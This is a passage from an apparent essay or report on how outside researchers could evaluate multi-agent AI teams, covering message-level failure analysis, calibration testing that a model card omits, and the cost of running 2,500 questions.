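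Researchers who can read a team's messages can tell such cases apart, as Tran and Kiela did with answers that got lost and Yu and colleagues did with the wrong deadline. With full access, a researcher could also correct a single message and rerun the rest of the task. If the final answer became right, that message probably helped cause the failure. The researcher would have to run both the original and corrected versions several times, because results can differ between runs by chance.

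Outsiders also can't test whether agreement between agents makes the team overconfident, because without the messages they don't know when the agents agreed. But they could repeat xAI's calibration test and report each mode's accuracy, the margins of error and whether the model was overconfident or underconfident, all of which the card omits.

This comparison would not be expensive. At the later prices, and with as many tokens per agent as in the earlier cost example, 2,500 questions would cost about $56 for the single agent and $225 for the team, before any search fees. Hard questions would need more tokens, but even at ten times the cost, the total would be less than $3,000.
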